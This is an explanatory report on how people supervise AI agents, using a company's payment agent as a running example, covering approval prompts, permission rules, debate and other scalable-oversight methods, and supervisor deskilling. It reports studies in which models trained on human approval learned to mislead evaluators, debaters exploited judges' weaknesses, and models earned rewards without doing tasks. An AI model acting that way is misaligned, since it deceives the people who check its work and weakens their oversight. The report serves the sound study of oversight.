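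Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its own product. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and the article doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused. Those who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early. Still, the testers did much worse than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who refused 45% of unsafe requests when given a short description. One plausible reason is that each tester saw only one unsafe request among many ordinary ones, while six of the volunteers' 12 requests were unsafe.

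Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (some cases had both problems). Reading such a prompt more carefully would not have helped. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

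People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving single steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

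### Permission rules that users write

A user who is tired of approval prompts could decide in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and spending. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

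One group approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those helped by the model. After adjustment, rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between rule writers and people helped by the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time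 once Yan included the time spent writing them.

The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rules group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

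Yan's experiment doesn't explain why the rule writers approved so much. Participants who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, so the people who answered them may have been more permissive. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the overall figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported similar feelings of control.

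Yan also recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random. Among the original participants, who were assigned at random, the gap with the first group was similar, at 25 points. People sometimes accept an action that goes beyond the task. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight.

A firm rule of "never" would have worked well for private information in the simulation, because every action of that kind went beyond the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it. An employer knows more than those participants did about what its agent needs, and can write such rules itself. The payment agent has no reason to send suppliers' bank details outside the company, so nobody should have to review such requests one by one.

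### Design rules for the payment agent

The evidence supports the following rules, though some of it comes from small studies or from companies describing their own products.

- Set the alarm threshold according to how many alarms the clerk will actually check. Bliss and colleagues found that people respond less often to less reliable alarms, although the air traffic controllers suggest that this matters less when a check takes only a glance.
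- Interrupt her before an action only if nobody can undo it, and collect the rest for review in batches. Zhong and colleagues showed that this can work for files, but the company needs its bank's help to hold payments in the same way.
- Show the limit she set, the exact action and its consequence together, with the figures to compare side by side. Unsafe approvals fell as Hossain and colleagues added facts, while the benefit of a summary over a log is less certain.
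- Base every tick on a record that the agent didn't write, and mark missing evidence as missing. With Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display, 12 people grew more confident in the errors they missed.
- Ask for the clerk's own finding first when a wrong approval would be expensive. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this kind reduce overreliance, but people dislike them.
- Replace "ask" with "allow" or "never" wherever the answer is already known. In Yan's experiment, "ask" mostly postponed the decision to a prompt that people then approved.
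- Don't count a routine click as a safeguard. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so the company should block known dangers in software and save the clerk's attention for cases that the software can't settle.

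## Judging work the supervisor could not have done

A better approval screen helps the clerk catch faults she would recognise if she saw them. It does little to help her catch the 20 payments a month that include the wrong tax, because she has no tax training. The company can pay a specialist to check the tax, but that will stop working if the agent becomes better at tax than the specialist.

People had this problem long before computers. Patients depend on surgeons, and elected politicians on civil servants, who know far more than they do. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied how to cope with the problem, and AI researchers have added methods in which one AI system helps a person judge another.

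### Paying someone who knows more

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work, and an agent is whoever does it, usually another person or a firm. The principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything. She may not know what the agent did (hidden action), as when a tax adviser bills for ten hours but may have worked only four. Or she may not know what the agent knows (hidden information), as when the adviser finds a legal way to lower her tax but doesn't mention it because it would reduce his fee.

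The usual remedy is to pay by outcome. Suppose careful work costs the adviser €400 in extra time and lowers the chance of a serious error from 10% to 2%. If the contract takes an amount D off his fee whenever the tax authority finds such an error, careful work saves him 0.08 × D on average, so it pays off once D exceeds €5,000. But even a careful adviser will lose D through bad luck one time in 50, and he will charge for that risk. He will also concentrate on whatever the contract measures, so if the company penalises him only for underpaid tax, he may have it overpay.

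Hidden action is easier to deal with when the agent is an AI, because software can log every step, although someone still has to make sense of the log. Payment by outcome is harder, because the AI has no money, career or reputation to lose. The firm that sells it does have a reputation, and a €5,000 deduction would give the firm a reason to test its product. A developer can also reward good results during training, which is the closest equivalent to paying the agent. But developers can reward only what somebody can score, and if the scorers favour answers that look right, the system may learn to produce such answers whether or not they are correct.

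Scholars have long disagreed about how much control people keep when they delegate to someone who knows more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two views of US lawmakers and the officials who work for them. Some scholars assumed officials would use their expertise to mislead, so that delegating meant giving up control. Others assumed oversight was enough to limit the problem. A company shouldn't assume either about an AI agent. It has to find out how much its supervisor can learn by checking.

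### Inspections and complaints

A supervisor can look for errors herself or wait for the people affected to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) called these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, members of Congress inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. With fire alarms, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress mostly preferred fire alarms, which took less of its time, and that critics were wrong to think it was neglecting oversight. Congress still uses both methods, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that its committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies.

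Complaints are useful when the supervisor knows less than the machine, because the person complaining doesn't need to understand the machine either. A supplier who is €420 short knows something went wrong. But people complain only if they notice a loss and want someone to fix it. Suppose 18 of the 35 payments for the wrong amount are too low and 17 are too high. The 18 underpaid suppliers will probably complain, and so will the five whose money went to a fraudster, though by then the money will be gone. The suppliers who received the 17 overpayments and 40 duplicates have no reason to complain. The company would hear about 23 of its 100 wrong payments, plus any tax errors that a supplier happened to notice.

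Complaints mostly reveal errors that hurt suppliers, so the company needs inspections to find the errors that benefit them. It can also ask each supplier for a monthly statement of the payments it has received, which will reveal many duplicate payments without anyone having to volunteer the information.

Human officials also have rivals, such as opposition parties and journalists, who gain by exposing their mistakes. An AI agent that handles all of a company's payments has no such rivals unless the company sets up another AI system to look for the agent's mistakes.

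### Choosing between experts

If the two AI systems disagree, the clerk has to decide which to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can make such a choice between two human experts without becoming an expert herself. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use, which carry over to AI systems unevenly:

| Evidence | With human experts | With AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each gives | One may answer every objection while the other can't | Both answer quickly and fluently, even when wrong |
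| Agreement from other experts | Counts if they reached their views at least partly independently | Copies of a model tend to repeat its mistakes |
| Appraisals and credentials | A degree usually implies a range of related skills | A high test score may not carry over to a similar task |
| Interests and biases | The novice can ask who pays each expert | Training may have favoured pleasing answers, and the seller has its own interests |
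| Track record | Builds up slowly over a career | Testers can collect thousands of cases quickly, but an update may make them out of date |

A novice will find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. But if one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, she can still infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman is more doubtful about judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they respond, because a well-coached witness can do both. Speed and smoothness are even less informative about AI systems, which are nearly always fast and fluent.

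Agreement can mislead as well. Suppose experts X and Y both say that a claim H is true. By Bayes' rule, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

P(X says H | H is true) / P(X says H | H is false)

and then by

P(Y says H | X says H and H is true) / P(Y says H | X says H and H is false)

Suppose experts X and Y are each right 90% of the time, and a novice starts at even odds on a claim. After hearing X endorse it, she should put the odds at 9 to 1. If Y agrees after working independently, the odds rise to 81 to 1. If Y only repeats X, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many more followers agree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that followers' agreement can sometimes count as evidence, for instance when human followers had good reasons for choosing their leader. But copies of a model don't choose which model to copy, so their agreement adds little.

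Different AI models don't make fully independent errors either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 416 people and two AI models from different developers on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.60, while people's errors had a correlation of about 0.41 with a model's. A human opinion therefore added more new information than a second model did, even though people were slightly less accurate.

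People's interests are often easier to discover than their expertise. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A company should be similarly wary of accuracy figures supplied by an agent's seller.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because statements that only experts can judge today may become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but anyone in the right town can see whether it happens. The clerk can't judge the agent's tax calculations, but she can read the tax authority's later decisions. If the authority checks 300 randomly chosen foreign invoices and finds no errors, the agent's error rate on such invoices is probably below 1%. This estimate applies only to the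 same version of the agent and the same kind of invoice.

The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement in this way. The payment company can avoid some of this difficulty by testing an AI agent on as many settled tax cases as it can find, which no human adviser would accept.

### Splitting, criticising and debating

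Track records help with kinds of work whose results eventually become clear. For other work, researchers have proposed scalable oversight methods, which let people judge work they could not judge unaided, often by giving them AI assistance. Most of these methods replace one difficult judgement with easier ones.

One method is to split a task into parts that a person can check. A clerk reviewing an AI agent's tax calculation could check where the supplier is based, what it sold, which rule the agent applied, and whether the arithmetic is right. But if a decision has ten parts and she judges each correctly 95% of the time, she gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, assuming her mistakes are independent. Someone also has to choose the right parts. If the list leaves out whether the supplier is registered for tax, every check can pass even though the total is wrong.

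Shi and colleagues had an AI model divide each question into parts, fill in the answers it was confident about and leave the rest to a person. With this help, groups of three people were right 64.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 62.5% without it. But on the questions the model got wrong on its own, their accuracy was 22% with help and 36% without it. On one set of questions, the model filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers and rarely had to add their own. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

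Another method has an AI system write a critique that points out possible faults, so that a person only has to decide whether each one is real. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model it had trained to criticise computer code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did not exceed its performance. In OpenAI's tests, people working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

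In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person judges which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose the payment agent claims that 1,200 invoices from one supplier add up to €480,000, and a rival system disagrees. The agent must give a subtotal for each half of the invoices, and the rival picks the half it disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after at most 11 splits, they disagree about a single invoice, which the clerk can open. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong at every stage, so the rival can always lead her to an error. If the total and all the subtotals are right, she ends up at an invoice that the agent reported correctly.

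The clerk settled a dispute about 1,200 invoices by reading only one of them. Irving and colleagues made the general point using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single argument can settle questions in a class called NP. If she watches two perfect debaters instead, she can settle questions in a class called PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. Real debaters aren't perfect, and many arguments can't be split into parts as neatly as a sum can. An AI system may also produce an argument so complicated that its rival can identify the conclusion as false but can't find the faulty step.

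### What people have to be good at

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that computer science alone could not show whether debate works. The method depends on how well people judge arguments, which biases affect them, whether training helps, and whether a good judge of one subject is also good at others. Only experiments with people can settle these questions. Irving and Askell suggested starting the experiments before AI systems could argue well, by having people play the debaters as well as the judge.

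Several research groups then ran such experiments, mostly with long stories and multiple-choice questions about them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a story write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story were no more accurate with the arguments than without them, though passages that people had picked from the story did help. In a second study that year, adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference.

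In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer exam questions, and questions about stories they had little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working without it. The study used a design called sandwiching, in which non-experts try to get good answers out of a model and researchers then compare those answers with ones known to be right.

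Debate worked better when it lasted longer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story. The judge could read only the short quotations that the debaters showed them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who saw the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without help.

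*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published later in 2024, showed what can happen when a single system learns to win approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with a standard method that rewards answers people are likely to approve, although developers want correct answers. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about stories and by 18 points for programs.

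More recent studies have trained models through debate, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate training improved accuracy on mathematics in one study, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another, models trained through debate were less likely to earn rewards without doing the task properly than models trained on an AI system's ratings.

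### Combining people's and AI systems' ratings

A company can have people judge only the cases an AI system is unsure about. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had an AI system and people recruited online check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI system judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. People decided only the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the AI system was right 60.5% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

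| Who decided | Correct, all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI system | 87.7% |
| The AI system, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI system had found | 91.3% |

Evidence helped people more reliably than the AI system's verdict did, because they could reason from the evidence instead of following the system's conclusion. On the uncertain sentences, search results and quotations raised a person's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the system's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the system's reasoning and verdict, they did even better when it was right but significantly worse when it was wrong. Parrish's judges had likewise benefited from passages but not from arguments.

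The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to report the results. The people who saw the evidence may also have had more practice from earlier rounds. When the researchers repeated the experiment with practised people, the combination without evidence reached 90.3%, and adding the evidence no longer helped. In that repeat, showing people the AI system's full output and confidence made them less accurate. People may need different help as they gain practice.

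Shi and colleagues tested whether the approach carried over to eight sets of questions related to AI safety. The better AI model answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and people answered another 12.7% correctly that the model got wrong, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 78% accuracy. But the best rules they found for choosing between the two were, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than relying only on whichever was better. A model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well.

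Jain's system worked on one kind of task, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy on that task. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules across different kinds of questions and also applied them to two sets of questions they had not used for fitting. The payment company should therefore set separate confidence thresholds for tax, amounts and bank details, and test each on past payments.

When people saw the AI model's three best answers, their accuracy on questions the model got wrong on its own fell from 37% to 21%. In terms of the earlier break-even condition, they spoiled fewer right answers but also corrected fewer wrong ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The fall matters most for dangerous errors. People judged 90% of detailed unsafe agent plans correctly without help, but 81% to 85% with either kind of AI help.

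### Recent debates with human judges

In experiments with 507 participants, Carro and colleagues tested debate on subjects that people knew little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, so that the researchers could see whether debate corrected it.

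| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge questions a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A group reads a debate, then votes | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate reliably improved on people's first answers, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than chance. The published percentages imply about 92 judges in that condition, too few to rule out guessing. Pooling the roughly 320 judges who answered the same question before and after a debate gives about 59% accuracy, which is better than chance but far below the 88% in Khan's experiment.

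Counting the judges' votes without discussion worked best, and letting them discuss the debate afterwards did not improve the results. Unlike in several experiments described earlier, judges' confidence was also a useful guide to whether they were right. Just over a quarter of judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and they were right 75% of the time. The company could act on confident verdicts and send the others to a specialist.

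AI judges gained less from debate than people did. When their instructions included no mistaken belief, one model's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while another's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. A company can't assume an AI judge will benefit from debate just because people do.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style could sway judges when both sides had the same facts. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side wrote more, used professional jargon or fallacies, or kept returning to an early point. These techniques moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The researchers had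 kept only versions that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect.

People were right 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed, so some of this gap may be because some stories were easier to judge. A company can still have judges read the two sides in random order, since this is easy to do. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who mentioned physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The people who mentioned it may have been better judges to begin with, so this doesn't prove that telling people to look for physical evidence would help.

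### Missing a text or missing a skill

Debate helped most when the only thing judges lacked was access to a text. Khan's and Michael's judges could understand the stories but weren't allowed to read them. If one debater claimed that a character was lying, the other could show the judge the line that proved otherwise. The judges in Carro's experiment lacked background knowledge, which a few hundred words couldn't fully supply. Carro and colleagues report that earlier studies in which debaters had no hidden text found that debate gave judges no consistent advantage over judges who answered directly.

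Debate doesn't always help judges who haven't read the full text. Parrish's judges hadn't read the whole story, and they gained nothing from the debates. Those debates had only one or two rounds, while Michael's judges could continue until they were ready to decide. Debate also doesn't help much when people can look things up for themselves. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people given two opposing AI arguments about each sentence did no better than people who did their own research.

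A debate between two AI systems is worth trying when the payment company's clerk can check the evidence herself. If the systems disagree about whether a contract allows a surcharge, one can quote the clause and she can read it. If they disagree about which country should tax a software licence, the case needs someone who knows tax law, because the clerk may be unable to apply the treaty even when the systems quote it correctly.

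*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which weaker AI systems supervised stronger ones. Every method tested did worse as the stronger system improved, but debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability. These results may not apply to human supervisors.

Wrong answers are also far more common in these experiments than in ordinary work. A single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right half the time. The payment agent is right 99% of the time. Suppose the clerk judges debates as well as Khan's participants did, and is right 88% of the time whether the agent is right or wrong. She corrects 88% of the wrong payments and wrongly overturns 12% of the right ones. By the break-even condition, her verdicts improve accuracy only if more than 12% of the payments are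 wrong. The company should therefore hold debates only about payments that already look doubtful, and treat a verdict against the agent as a reason to gather more evidence.

### Whether persuasion beats truth

The case for debate assumes that it is easier to defend the truth than a lie. That assumption might fail if AI systems can make either side sound convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On UK policy questions, AI systems changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. In a separate test, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real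 money.

Much of the advantage came from how much the AI systems wrote. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments by Hackenburg's group, AI systems persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts, while personalising the message had little effect. In those experiments, changes that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A supervisor who can't check a system's claims is poorly placed to resist this kind of persuasion.

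In these conversations, however, each person heard from only one persuader, with no rival to point out errors, and most of the questions were about political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. In a debate between two copies of the same model with equal word limits, neither side has an advantage in speed or volume. Some direct evidence also suggests that skilled persuasion can help judges find the truth. Judges in Khan's study became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Michael and colleagues compared human debaters with less skilled AI debaters and found that greater skill made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

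On this evidence, an agent that argues for its own work unopposed is the greater danger. Debate reduces that danger but doesn't remove it, since the techniques in Liu's experiment worked even though an opponent could reply. Limiting the length of arguments and using software to check quotations against the original document would remove some of a persuasive system's advantages.

To catch the tax errors, the company could have another developer's model recalculate the tax on every foreign invoice without seeing the payment agent's answer. When the two agree, the specialist checks a random sample of those invoices, because both may have made the same mistake. When they disagree, each explains its answer in up to 100 words and quotes the rule it relies on, and the specialist decides. If she can't tell which is right, the company should hold the payment and ask the tax authority for a ruling.

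## Choosing, training and organising supervisors

The tax specialist can settle a disputed payment only if she still knows tax law well and has the time and authority to disagree with the agent. Once a company has chosen its checks, it has to decide who will carry them out, how these supervisors will keep their skills, how long they should work at a stretch, what to reward them for, and whether they may stop the agent without penalty.

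### Who should supervise

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of people who could supervise an AI system. Domain experts know the work and can judge whether an output is right, while oversight experts are trained to detect the ways AI systems fail. The paper doesn't compare how well the two groups perform, but the coding experiment described earlier gives some indication. More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone who doesn't know how a refund should affect a bill is unlikely to test whether the software handles refunds correctly.

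Someone can use AI agents without studying how a particular agent fails. People who had seen an automated aid fail during training later checked it more thoroughly, so a company can start with someone who knows the work and train her on faults from the agent's records. An oversight expert is more useful for problems that look alike in every department, such as an agent reporting actions it never took.

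Domain experts who supervise an AI system tend to go back to doing the job themselves. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer and comparing their mark with the system's. All four groups of participants later judged this inefficient, and two groups designed a screen with no accept or reject button for individual answers, to avoid prompting them to mark everything again. The payments clerk should also have specific instructions, such as checking the held payments and phoning about changed accounts, because telling her to "check the agent's work" could lead her to redo it.

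### Which skills pilots keep

A supervisor who no longer does the work may lose the knowledge she was hired for, as Bainbridge warned. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested for this loss in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, using 16 airline pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

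Most could still control the aircraft by hand. On arrival they strayed from 10% of assigned altitudes when flying manually and 2% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when they missed up to 38% of assigned speeds. Keeping track of the flight and diagnosing faults went much worse:

| Error without the usual automation | Pilots, out of 16 |
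|---|---|
| Didn't set the final approach course | 4 |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Left the assigned altitude when one altimeter was faulty | 12 |
| Triggered a stall warning when all airspeed readings were wrong | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that an instrument was wrong, but many didn't work out what to do about it. Five never compared the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. After the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added power.

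The researchers also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But weaker pilots may daydream more, which would also explain the correlations. The study had no comparison group and hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so it can't show that automation caused their difficulties.

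An experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published in 1971 provides better evidence of a loss of skill. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees still controlled the aircraft well, but they remembered the procedures less well. Together, the two studies suggest that practice should concentrate on diagnosis. It should also include unfamiliar faults, because the pilots who reported some training with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others.

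### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the same doctors before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, and it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

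The 19 doctors had all performed more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

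Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the rate before the AI arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the AI made doctors less motivated and focused when they worked without it. An employer might reverse those effects more easily than a loss of skill.

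A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
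|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. A moderate loss is still possible, because the figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

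Taishi Okumura and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), an observational study of 4,712 examinations at one centre over three years. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline, even though the doctors also worked in rooms that had it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss in medicine, the Polish one.

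These results are only partly reassuring for other jobs. A doctor using the AI keeps practising because she still guides the instrument and looks at the bowel. The payments clerk, who no longer pays any invoices, is more like the pilots who left navigation to a computer.

### Keeping the clerk in practice

The clerk could process 15 invoices a week from start to finish without seeing the agent's answer. At ten minutes each, this takes about 11 hours a month and raises her supervision time from 58 hours to 69, still below the 112 available. Most should be awkward invoices, with part deliveries, credit notes or foreign suppliers. Comparing her answers with the agent's afterwards gives her feedback that she rarely gets from ordinary review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that employers should require such practice and not rely on each person's good intentions.

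New staff may need more practice at doing the work by hand, because they have no old skill to maintain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later examinations, but those trainees still did the examinations themselves. A clerk who joins the company after it has started using the agent should spend her first weeks paying invoices by hand.

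### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". A supervisor who hands over the work practises it less. She also has to check many steps that are mostly fine, so she takes shortcuts, such as treating a fluent summary as a sign of accuracy. As her skill and attention decline, she approves more than she should.

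A supervisor's approvals may be used to train the agent. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and an approval can count as evidence that the agent did well. If an attentive supervisor rejects 60 of 100 wrong payments, the other 40 will be labelled as good. If she is tired and rejects only 20, that number will rise to 80. An agent trained on those labels may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. That would weaken the next round of supervision further, without any developer intending it.

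The paper argues a position and reports no new experiments, but other experiments support some of its steps. They show that people over-rely on machines that usually work, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made models more convincing but no more accurate. However, their evaluators were short of time rather than worn down by months of supervising. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show. The full loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

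Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine judge the pages it returns, whereas people using an agent have to authorise its actions while keeping track of a plan in progress. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people won't manage it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already begun to adapt by splitting work into pieces they could test.

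Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary, but not that they will solve the problem, as others think. They point out that a tired person has to read them, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. She would also still need rest and a knowledge of tax law, however good the screen is.

The last objection is that supervision will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' preferences won't produce them if users prefer fluent and agreeable answers. Their reply is convincing for decisions a company has to make now, but it can't show how much supervision later systems will need.

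Even without proof that the feedback loop exists, a developer can weaken it by training only on approvals that someone has checked independently. The payment company should ask its supplier whether the clerk's clicks become training data.

### Breaks, rotation and shifts

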